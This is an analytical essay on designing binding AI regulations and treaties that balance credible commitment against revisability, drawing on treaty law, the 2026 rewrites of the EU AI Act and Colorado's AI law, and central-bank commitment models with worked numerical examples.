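# Binding AI rules: making commitments credible while keeping them revisable

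## The trade-off and the legal devices that set it

Governments have begun to write binding rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and they must decide how hard each rule should be to change. A rule that is hard to change lets companies, investors and other countries plan around it. It also preserves its authors' mistakes, which may be many when the technology is young. Lawmakers can keep an easily changed rule up to date, but competition can also gradually weaken it.

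Suppose a government announces a training compute threshold, a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Starting in two years, any company that wants to exceed the limit must first pass safety tests run by independent inspectors. Because they believe the announcement, one firm builds a testing laboratory, and a rival state that had been preparing to outspend everyone adopts the same limit. Two years later, the rival has slowed down, so a burst of unrestricted training would put the government's own companies ahead, and the laboratory exists whether or not the law ever applies. Relaxing the rule is now more attractive than keeping it, even though announcing it was the right move at the time.

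Economists call this time inconsistency. The best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out once others have acted on it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott won a Nobel Prize partly for formalizing this problem in economic policy. As Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, explains their work, people adjust to the announcement, and their adjustments remove part of the government's original reason for the policy.

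The remedy is a credible commitment, a promise others can rely on because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) instead defines a commitment as credible when other actors believe the promiser will follow through. But actors can believe a promise that nothing backs, as the firm with the laboratory did. The first definition is more useful for drafting a law, because a drafter can write consequences for breaking a promise into the text.

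### Rivals and investors

The rival state in the example fears being overtaken. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models this with two blocs that can each stay in an AI agreement or race. An uncoordinated race carries a risk of catastrophe for both. The agreement is more stable if defecting first raises a bloc's chance of winning only slightly, and if the agreement greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe. Each side also has to know what the other is doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats assurance that nobody is running a secret project as a key aim of any such treaty.

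When that assurance is missing, governments tend to promise little. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a cycle in which every major player endorses "responsible AI" and then delays or weakens the concrete constraints. The G7's risk reports on advanced models, for example, are voluntary. But a promise may be useful even if it isn't fully credible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not trample them if AI gave it a decisive advantage. This looks very hard if they are already sure that it would. If they are uncertain, which the paper describes as more realistic, partial reassurance might be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war.

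Investors have a different worry, hold-up, in which the terms change after they have made an investment they cannot recover. Blackmon and Zeckhauser, in *Fragile Commitments And The Regulatory Process*, analyse it for regulated utilities, whose capital a regulator can in effect appropriate once the company has sunk it. They argue that even a regulator who cares only about consumers does better by committing to repay investors. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. Levy and Spiller concluded that long-term investment does not happen without commitment, and that commitment may require inflexible rules. They also found that quite different procedures worked acceptably, provided something kept officials from acting arbitrarily.

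For AI, hold-up can come from relaxing the threshold, which strands the testing laboratory, or from tightening it, which strands a data centre sized for models now over the limit. AI developers may even want the government to bind itself to a rule. In the model of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), companies that develop AI in sequence prefer some regulations to none, because the law backs up agreements they make with each other before investing. They would pay up to their joint gain for that backing. However, the model takes the regulation as given, so it does not include a regulator who might later relax it.

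A government can compensate an investor after changing its mind, but it is much harder to see what would compensate a state that has lost a military or technological lead. Rivals therefore need protection that works in advance, such as warning time.

### Why early rules go wrong

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the standard argument for keeping decisions changeable. He argued that people can control a technology in its early stages but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the delay to politics: once a technology is widely deployed, groups with an interest in its continued use gather around it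 and resist controls.

Groups also come to defend existing rules. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier borrows an example from the technology writer Timothy B. Lee. US regulations require drivers of stopped long-haul trucks to set out warning triangles, but a driverless truck has nobody to do this. Warning lights on the truck would work instead, but some unions want to keep the rule, and regulators have not yet approved the lights.

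*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies the dilemma to AI, notes that Collingridge did not think it was hopeless. According to Genus and Stirling, his advice included choosing paths that people can correct later, keeping several technical options open, and preferring many small units to a few huge ones.

Control of technology since 1980 has also gone better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that industrial democracies have managed many risks well, either because the mechanism of harm was familiar (a new engine still emits known pollutants) or because engineers could build layers of precaution into a small number of facilities, as with nuclear power and civil aviation. Control has gone worse where the mechanism of harm was new, where the risk depended on how people responded to the technology, or where the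 capability was diffuse and hard to define. General-purpose AI seems closer to these harder cases, although the largest models are trained in relatively few places.

Designing a rule is difficult because time inconsistency and honest learning produce the same visible act. A government that relaxes its compute threshold will cite new evidence whether it has learned something or merely spotted an advantage. Most of the devices below can be read as attempts to allow changes based on learning while making opportunistic changes slow, public or damaging to whoever makes them.

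### What a drafter can set

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a hypothetical in which the NATO members and China agree to cap training compute, while some states outside the agreement have a smaller but real ability to build advanced AI.

**Amendment.** An amendment changes the text of a treaty or statute, and the drafter decides how many must agree to it. Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, by supermajority, unanimity, delay or cost. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) gives the example of a law that bans bicycles in the park and lets only a two-thirds majority repeal the ban. The two-thirds requirement must also apply to its own repeal, or a bare majority could repeal it first and then the ban.

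The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets default rules for matters that a treaty's parties have not settled themselves (FCDO, 1980). Under Article 40, an amendment to a multilateral treaty binds only the states that accept it. If every party except China accepted a lower compute limit, the others would have to observe the lower limit toward one another, but the old limit would still govern their relations with China. In a race between two leading powers, an amendment that one of them rejected would achieve very little.

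Article 40 applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides", so a treaty can allow **adjustment**, a change to its numbers or technical lists that binds all parties without new ratification. A compute limit is an obvious candidate. As Finke notes, better data and algorithms keep improving AI even under a fixed cap, so a limit that was strict when the parties signed may be lax a few years later. But adjustment can bind a state to a figure it dislikes, which gives states a reason to keep the list of adjustable items short.

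**Duration and sunset clauses.** A treaty can run for a fixed term or indefinitely. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it, so opponents need only block renewal rather than win repeal. Finke recommends five years for the compute agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He acknowledges that developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the last months preparing to race, and that the expiry date gives lobbyists a target. Frazier favours sunsets for AI laws but warns that vague ones leave companies guessing whether the law will survive, which brings back the investor's problem.

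**Withdrawal and notice.** A withdrawal clause sets out when a state may leave a treaty and how long it stays bound after giving notice. Finke bases his notice period on construction times. He supposes that a state outside the agreement gets enough chips to train at the compute limit and starts building a data centre. The quickest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so he recommends four months' notice to let the signatories respond before they lose their lead. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study he cites. Finke accepts that construction may speed up. A notice period can therefore go out of date, just as a compute limit can. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if there were no credible challenger outside the agreement.

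Some treaties include a survival clause, which keeps the treaty's protections in force for a time after a state leaves. The clause matters most to investors, because Article 70 of the Vienna Convention otherwise releases a departing state from its future obligations under the treaty.

An **escape clause** lets a party suspend an obligation for a time, under stated conditions, without leaving the treaty. Article 57 permits suspension on whatever terms the treaty itself provides. Without one, a government struggling to meet one obligation would have to break it or abandon them all, because Article 44 normally requires a state that withdraws to withdraw from the whole treaty. During a suspension, Article 72 requires parties to avoid acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption. That duty could be hard to meet under an AI agreement, because a state cannot easily give up what it learned from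 a training run carried out during the suspension.

A national security exception is a kind of escape clause that a state invokes to protect its security. A national security exclusion instead limits the scope of the law, so security activities fall outside it and nobody has to invoke or justify anything.

A **review conference** is a scheduled meeting at which the parties assess a treaty and may agree to change or extend it. It guarantees only a discussion, since any change must still satisfy the amendment or adjustment rules. Regulatory reviews, the domestic equivalent, have a mixed record. Frazier reports that nine US federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very little, whereas a study of hundreds of later reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies revised, clarified or deleted text 90 percent of the time. The outcome apparently depends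 heavily on who holds the review and whether they want to act on it.

### When the text is silent

Treaty law makes leaving difficult by default. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no provision on termination or withdrawal, Article 56 rules out leaving unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. A drafter who wanted a firm AI treaty could therefore leave out any withdrawal provision. Finke doubts that this would work well, because a state with no lawful way out may cheat, or may refuse to sign in the first place.

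Article 62 covers fundamental changes of circumstances only under narrow conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. Finke thinks the most likely AI case would be a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. But negotiators who discuss that scenario, or rapid AI progress generally, have foreseen it, so their states may lose the right to invoke it. States that want an exit for such events would be wise to write one into the treaty.

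Another way out is Article 60, which lets an innocent party suspend a multilateral treaty for itself if another state's material breach radically changes every party's position. A state secretly exceeding a shared compute limit seems to fit this description.

By contrast, a legislature can normally repeal any ordinary statute that an earlier one enacted, and if two statutes conflict, the later one prevails. Sanders (2021), in *State Con Law Case of the Week*, traces the idea to the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who held that acts limiting the power of later parliaments are not binding. Limits on a legislature generally have to come from a constitution rather than an ordinary statute. The usual justification for letting legislatures undo earlier laws is that today's majority should govern itself.

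Posner and Vermeule argue for abolishing the rule that one legislature cannot bind the next. Lenders might charge a government less if repudiating its debt required a supermajority, and lawmakers already shape the future through sunset clauses and new agencies. They concede that a later majority could evade an entrenched law without repealing it, for example by ordering the park police to ignore cyclists when the law bans bicycles from the park, but reply that lawyers routinely deal with disguised conflicts between laws. That reply seems weaker for AI rules, because a government can leave them unenforced by cutting its AI inspectorate's budget, which contradicts no statute.

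Serkin observes in *Entrenching Environmentalism* that, in land-use law, governments mostly make promises that the recipients know are unenforceable. Contracts partly solve this problem. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.*, Congress had changed banking law in a way that stopped the government from honouring agreements with savings institutions. The U.S. Supreme Court left the new law in place but held the government liable for damages. Legislators can also make repeal politically harder. Levinson and Sachs point out that politicians can entrench a policy without formal devices. As the example of the firm with the testing laboratory suggests, once enough companies have invested in complying with a rule, some of them will defend it.

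So someone drafting an AI treaty has to decide which exits to add, while someone drafting an AI statute has to make repeal difficult. Ten cases show how such choices have worked out. Promises to firms and the public come first, because courts and markets penalize breaking them: the AI laws that the EU and Colorado rewrote before they applied, central banks, Spain's payments to solar investors, and AI companies' safety pledges. The remaining cases are promises between states on trade, arms control, ozone, Antarctic mining and whaling, and the draft treaties on superintelligence. Most of them are older than AI regulation, which is too recent to have a long history of amendments, suspensions and withdrawals.

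## The EU AI Act and Colorado's AI law: rewritten before they applied

The European Union's AI Act and Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 both became law in mid-2024. Both put their heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI, mostly systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school, and gave companies roughly two years to prepare. Between May and July 2026, shortly before those duties would have started, Colorado replaced its law with a narrower one and the EU postponed the high-risk part of its Act.

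### How the EU can change the Act

The Act's articles contain its definitions, bans, main duties and start dates. Changing them takes the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, makes a proposal, and both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have to agree. The EU passed the Act the same way, so the articles aren't entrenched. They are still harder to change than many national statutes, because only the Commission can make the proposal and the Council normally needs votes from 55 percent of member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population.

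The Commission can change some details of the AI Act more easily, through delegated acts. It adopts these alone, and they take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The EU's treaties allow this only for "non-essential elements" of a law. Under Article 97 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission holds this power for renewable five-year periods, and either institution can revoke it at any time.

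Article 7 applies this procedure to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. The Commission can add a use if it falls within an area already on the list, such as employment or law enforcement, and is at least as risky as those already listed. It can remove a use only if the risk is no longer significant and the removal doesn't lower the Act's overall level of protection. Article 6 exempts systems that play only a minor part in a listed use, for example by doing a narrow procedural task. The Commission can also revise those exemptions if doing so doesn't lower overall protection.

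Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and the developer of such a model takes on extra duties. The Commission can amend this threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and Article 51 doesn't require it to preserve the overall level of protection when it does. This makes the threshold, which is the closest thing in the Act to a compute limit, one of the easiest parts of the Act to loosen.

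Under Article 112, the Commission must assess every year whether Annex III and the banned practices in Article 5 need changing, and wider evaluations start in 2028. As with a treaty's review conference, nobody has to act on the findings. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, so none of these procedures applies to them.

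The Commission can update the high-risk list but has little freedom to weaken it. It also can't change when the duties begin, so the EU had to pass legislation to give companies more time.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act on 19 November 2025 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The proposal was part of a larger package that would also amend EU law on data protection, privacy and cybersecurity. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), legislators separated the AI proposal from the package and fast-tracked it so that the new deadlines would take effect before 2 August 2026, when most duties for high-risk AI systems were originally due to start. They were still negotiating the rest of the package when the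 AI proposal became law.

Negotiators had expected a deal in late April but, as Mondaq (2026) reports, disagreed over Annex I, the list of product safety laws that determines which AI-equipped products count as high-risk. They had agreed on a text by 13 May, when the Council promised in a letter to approve it, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The Omnibus entered into force as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 27 July, six days before the deadline. For about eight months, a company selling CV-screening software in Europe could not be sure whether it had to comply by August 2026 or more than a year later.

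The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, a delay of 16 months. For AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys, they start on 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators explained why they had changed the original date. The technical standards that tell providers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing systems, and legislators thought keeping the date would raise costs by more than they could justify. This seems basically right, since a company can't easily certify a system against a standard that doesn't exist. But the standards are part of the EU's own plan for the Act, so legislators were mostly correcting their timetable rather than responding to anything they had learned about AI.

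The Commission had proposed that the duties start once it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than the two dates above. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. The Commission's version would have tied the start more closely to actual progress on the standards and guidance, but companies would have had to guess when the Commission would act. Fixed dates let them plan, although the standards could be late again. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

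Some systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties for much longer than 16 months. The duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. Under the recitals, one lawfully sold unit is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. A company that launches a hiring tool in mid-2027 can therefore keep selling it to private employers after December 2027 without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities face a separate requirement. This protects companies against hold-up, since the new rules can't make a finished product unsellable. But it also rewards them for launching early and then avoiding significant improvements, even if the software needs them.

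The Omnibus weakened some duties outright. Companies now have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, rather than ensure that it is sufficient. A narrower definition of "safety component" takes some systems out of the high-risk category. Machinery moves to its own product safety law, but the Commission has to write comparable AI requirements into that law, to apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers can still rely on standards developed for the AI Act, so their work to meet those standards keeps some of its legal value. Legislators also gave the Commission a delegated power to limit high-risk duties where a sector's own law gives at least equivalent protection, provided the overall level of protection doesn't fall.

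Other changes made the Act stricter. The Omnibus bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the provider of a general-purpose image tool is liable if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate, but not merely because the tool could produce it. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content has applied since the same date for systems on the market before August, whose providers got four extra months. The Omnibus also widened the powers of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

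This counts against the view that reopening the Act simply let industry dismantle it. I wouldn't put too much weight on the bans, though. Few companies wanted to defend "nudifier" apps, so banning them is weak evidence of whether legislators would impose a costly duty on firms that objected. The treatment of general-purpose models is better evidence, because their developers have had duties since August 2025 and the Commission gained the power to fine them on 2 August 2026, as planned.

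Some critics think the Omnibus changed too little. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". If she is right that the Act is too demanding, the EU has only postponed a bad rule, and companies will face much the same one in December 2027.

### Colorado starts again

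Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed SB 24-205 on 17 May 2024. The law required companies that build or use high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", with civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reports that when Polis signed the law, he issued a statement expressing reservations about its effect on innovation and competition. Five other leading Colorado Democrats later pressed the legislature for a delay. One of them was Phil Weiser, the attorney general, who would have had to enforce the law.

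Colorado legislators delayed the AI law in a special session in August 2025. They moved its start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). The next change replaced the whole law.

Federal pressure came in between, in December 2025, when President Trump issued Executive Order 14365. He directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome laws. Only Congress, a court or the state itself can undo a state law, but an executive order can make keeping one more expensive through lawsuits and lost funding.

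On 17 March 2026 a working group convened by Polis published a proposed rewrite of SB 24-205. On 9 April the AI company xAI sued to block the law. The company argued that it compelled speech, regulated business outside Colorado and left key terms too vague. xAI also objected that the law's definition of discrimination exempted unequal treatment meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

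Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic senator who sponsored the original law, also sponsored the new one, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes its support as broad and bipartisan. From 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when they use automated tools in important decisions. If someone is turned down, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. That person can then correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a human to reconsider, although the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for risk management programmes and annual impact assessments.

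Colorado dropped most of the work a company had to do before anyone was harmed and kept duties that mostly arise afterwards. However, Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) notes that the new law confirms companies' liability under existing anti-discrimination law and voids contracts that would shift the cost of a company's own discriminatory use of AI onto someone else. A company that breaks the new rules usually gets 60 days to fix the problem before the attorney general sues, but a sunset clause ends this grace period on 1 January 2030, making the law stricter.

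The law may not be enforced in January. On 27 April, at the joint request of xAI and the state, a federal court ordered that the attorney general not pursue violations that occur up to 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order covers both SB 24-205 and any law that replaced it, so more than two weeks before Polis signed SB 26-189, Colorado had already agreed not to enforce it during that period. If the court hasn't ruled by the first weeks of 2027, the attorney general may never pursue companies that break the law in those weeks. People can still sue under other anti-discrimination laws.

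xAI has to file its request within 28 days of the final adoption of the state's implementing rules. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reported in late November that the state's Department of Law had adopted them, with some formal steps left before they become final, and that xAI might not file at all. At the start of December the law was still due to take effect on 1 January.

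Federal criticism of Colorado's 2024 law continued after its repeal. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July 2026 on a federal proposal that singled out the law two months after Colorado had replaced it.

### What the early movers lost

SB 24-205 gave companies a reason to prepare early. A company could defend itself against the attorney general by showing that it followed a recognized risk framework, such as the one published by the US standards agency NIST, and that it had found and fixed its violations through testing, user feedback or internal review. Jones Walker writes that this defence "shaped many compliance budgets", but SB 26-189 does not include it.

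This is a fairly mild form of hold-up. The companies that built these programmes lost the legal benefit they had paid for, but they also escaped the duty of reasonable care that made the defence worth having. Much of the work may still be useful for reassuring customers or defending a discrimination claim. But under this statute, a lender that spent $1 million on a programme to earn the defence now has no advantage over a competitor that spent nothing.

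Companies now have a fairly clear reason to delay preparing for the next AI law, and a simple calculation shows how strong that reason might be. Suppose a company can prepare now, or wait and pay 25 percent more for a last-minute rush if the law survives. If legislators repeal the law, the early work is worthless and the company that waited pays nothing. Waiting is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of repeal is above 20 percent. (In general, with a rush premium of k, the break-even chance is k/(1+k).) This leaves out fines for missing the deadline and any lasting value of the early work, both of which favour preparing now. Still, after 2026, a 20 percent chance that legislators will rewrite an AI law before it applies doesn't seem like an overestimate.

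Companies that prepared early for the EU AI Act started sooner than they needed to, but they lost less than those that prepared early for Colorado's law. The law firm White & Case doubts that the EU's extension materially reduces the work companies have to do, so most of the early work should still help them comply.

Colorado may have repeated part of the EU's timing problem with its new law, which starts on 1 January. The state adopted the detailed rules only in November. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months between final rules and compliance. The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that a policy statement doesn't bind future enforcement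 decisions, and wanted the state to write the policy into the rules if it couldn't grant a delay. Business groups therefore don't always want flexible rules, since this one wanted the attorney general's leniency to be hard to change.

### Erosion or correction

Both episodes can be read as competition wearing down rules that legislators had been right to pass. xAI argued in its complaint that Colorado was substituting its own preferences for "the national economic and security imperative of American AI dominance". In Europe, supporters of the Omnibus talked about competitiveness. Delay hurts job applicants and borrowers most, and they mostly don't know that an AI system has assessed them and are badly placed to lobby. When the court ordered the standstill, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy group, complained that Colorado had again delayed protecting people from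 real harms, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026).

The other reading is that legislators corrected bad laws. The order of events in Colorado partly supports this. Polis criticized SB 24-205 on the day he signed it, and Rodriguez had called it "just a first step". Four months before the executive order, the legislature postponed the law, and the working group published its rewrite three weeks before xAI sued. Neither the lawsuit nor the order can have started the revision. They could still have affected how much of the old law survived, since the working group published its draft after the order, and legislators voted while the Justice Department was challenging the law in court.

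My best guess is that Colorado replaced its law mainly to correct it, but agreed to the standstill mainly because of pressure. The state had its own reasons to prefer a narrower law. I find it much harder to see what it could have learned by April about the flaws of a statute that didn't exist yet, although it did get a pause in the litigation in return. In the EU, late standards are a good reason for the postponement, but they don't explain the weaker literacy duty or the special treatment of machinery. Legislators justified those changes by citing compliance burdens and overlapping laws.

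We could learn more from data on what companies spent than from the official explanations. If SB 24-205 was a bad law, the companies that tried hardest to comply should have faced high costs for little benefit, or failed to work out what the law required. If it was a workable law weakened by lobbying, those companies should have complied at a tolerable cost, and the loudest complaints should have come from companies that had barely started to comply.

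If few companies were ready for Colorado's law by spring 2026, the law may have been unworkable, or companies may have stopped preparing in August 2025, when the first delay suggested that more changes were coming. Monthly figures for compliance spending could distinguish these explanations. If spending was rising until the delay and then collapsed, companies were unready because they expected the law to be revised, so their lack of readiness is a poor argument for revising it.

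Investment data could test Polis's worry about innovation. If the law deterred companies, the use of AI in hiring and lending should have grown more slowly in Colorado than in similar states after May 2024, then caught up once the replacement passed. However, xAI claimed that the law imposed requirements nationwide. If companies did change their products everywhere, the other states would show the effect too, and the comparison would understate it.

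For the EU, the useful comparison is between sectors. If companies in sectors with usable standards or existing safety assessments were ready for August 2026 and the others weren't, missing standards really were the obstacle. If nobody was ready, companies may have been waiting for the postponement.

Very little of this seems to have informed the decisions. Crenshaw complained in October 2026 that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its new rules would cost. But according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, anyone could have requested a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the draft rules' publication. Jones Walker, a law firm that advises companies on compliance, gives no figures to support its remark about compliance budgets.

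The EU will provide a better test in December 2027, because the official reason for the delay, that the standards weren't ready, can be checked. If legislators postpone the duties again even though the standards are ready, the new delay will be hard to call a correction. If the standards are late again, outsiders will be about as unsure as they are now whether the delay is a correction, and companies will have even less reason to prepare early.

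## Central banks: a rule with a costly override

Legislators in Brussels and Denver could rewrite their AI laws as soon as they had the votes. Many governments have made it harder for themselves to change interest rates by handing the decision to an independent central bank. Some keep a power to overrule the bank, but using it is public and awkward. Economists worked out much of the case for such arrangements between 1977 and 1992, with models that show fairly precisely what a government gains and loses by binding itself.

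### Rules against discretion

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate time inconsistency with a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, so it announces that it won't pay for levees. But once people have built houses, protecting them is the government's best choice. People expect this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for levees. This happens even though the policymaker isn't "stupid or evil", as Kydland and Prescott put it.

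Their main application was inflation. In the models they used, unemployment falls when inflation is higher than people expect, so the government is always tempted to raise inflation unexpectedly. Workers and firms come to expect the higher inflation, so the country gets it with no extra jobs.

A standard version of the argument writes society's loss as:

L = π² + λ(π − πᵉ + ε − k)²

Here π is the departure from the rule, such as inflation above target, and πᵉ is the departure people expected. Employment rises with the surprise, π − πᵉ, and with a shock ε, which averages zero and is negative in a recession. The government wants employment to be k above its normal level, which constantly tempts it to break the rule. The weight λ measures how much missing that goal matters compared with breaking the rule. People form expectations before the shock, and the government acts after it. For a compute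 limit, π could be how far the government lets its companies exceed the limit, and k the lead it wants over a rival.

Under a rigid rule, π and πᵉ are both zero. If the shocks have variance σ², the expected loss is λk² + λσ².

Under discretion, the government takes πᵉ as given and minimizes L, which gives π = λ(πᵉ + k − ε)/(1 + λ). People can do this calculation too. Averaging over the shocks gives πᵉ = λk, so they expect exactly the inflation that the temptation produces. The expected loss is λ(1 + λ)k² + λσ²/(1 + λ).

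Compared with the rigid rule, discretion adds λ²k² to the loss because of the temptation and subtracts λ²σ²/(1 + λ) by responding to shocks. The rigid rule is therefore better when σ² < (1 + λ)k², that is, when shocks are small relative to the temptation.

Suppose λ and k are both 1, and the shock is −3, 0 or +3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The variance is 1.8, just under the cutoff of 2, and the expected loss is 2.8 under the rigid rule and 2.9 under discretion. But if the two large shocks each had a probability of 0.12, discretion would have the lower expected loss. A drafter who doesn't know how often emergencies will happen can't confidently choose between the two.

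The best conceivable rule would let the government respond to shocks but never to the temptation, setting π = −λε/(1 + λ). This would cut the loss to 1.9. But people could rely on such a rule only if they could check that the shock was real.

### Reputation and delegation

A government might keep the rigid rule to protect its reputation, even without a legal device. With the same numbers but no shocks, the loss is 1 each year if the government keeps the rule, while a surprise cuts this year's loss to 0.5. If people then distrust the government for one year, next year's loss is 2 instead of 1. The government keeps the rule as long as it cares at least half as much about next year's losses as about this year's.

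Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, found a less complete form of this protection. In their example, the outcome is a weighted average of the outcomes under the ideal rule and under discretion, with more weight on discretion when the policymaker discounts the future heavily. This is a bad sign for AI promises made during a race, because a government that expects one side to win decisively within two years has little reason to care about its reputation after that.

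Another option is to give the decision to someone less tempted to inflate. Rogoff (1985) showed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* that society can gain by appointing a central banker who puts more weight on inflation, relative to employment, than society does. The best banker's extra concern about inflation is large but finite, because a banker who cared only about inflation would do nothing for employment after a large shock. In the worked example, the best banker uses a λ of about 0.4 instead of 1, and the expected loss falls to about 2.23.

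Rogoff's banker still responds too weakly to shocks. *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes instead a central bank that shares society's priorities but has an inflation target below the rate society wants. The bank's temptation to inflate then raises inflation to about the right level. In the worked example, this achieves the ideal 1.9.

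For AI, a legislature could appoint regulators who worry more about accidents than ministers do, or set a safety target stricter than it expects to achieve. Both arrangements depend on the government leaving the regulator alone, and a later government can appoint different people. A numerical limit is also much easier to write into law than a regulator's preferences.

A central bank's ability to commit seems to matter a great deal. In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues model a central bank that can't commit and find a large welfare loss compared with inflation targeting.

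### An override at a price

Susanne Lohmann extended Rogoff's model in 1992 to deal with large shocks. *Executive Override of Central Banks* (Salib and Skinner, 2020) explains that the government in her model can overrule the central bank but suffers politically for doing so, for example because it has to disclose the override.

In the worked example, suppose for simplicity that the central bank applies the rigid rule mechanically, and that the government can override the rule at a cost of 3 and then choose π itself. Overriding saves λ²(πᵉ + k − ε)²/(1 + λ) before this cost, so the government does it only when the saving exceeds 3.

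Suppose people expect an override only when the shock is −3. The average departure they expect is then about 0.21, and the government faces these choices:

| Shock | Probability | Loss if the rule holds | Loss after an override, before its cost | Saving | Override? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.1 | 17.73 | 8.86 | 8.86 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.47 | 0.73 | 0.73 | No |
| +3 | 0.1 | 3.20 | 1.60 | 1.60 | No |

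The government does what people expected, so this is an equilibrium. The expected loss, including the cost of the override, is about 2.68, which is lower than under either the rigid rule or discretion. By accepting that cost, the government shows that it thinks the emergency is serious, so nobody has to verify the shock.

If the cost of an override is lowered to 2, the same behaviour is still an equilibrium, and the loss falls to about 2.58. But a second equilibrium appears, in which people expect overrides in ordinary years as well, and the departure they expect rises to about 1.09. Keeping the rule in an ordinary year then means unexpectedly low inflation, which hurts employment. An override saves about 2.19 in such a year, so it is worth the cost of 2. The government overrides the bank 90% of the time, as people expected, and the loss is about 4.93. Even without the 1.8 that comes from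 the cost of the overrides, this loss is larger than with no rule at all.

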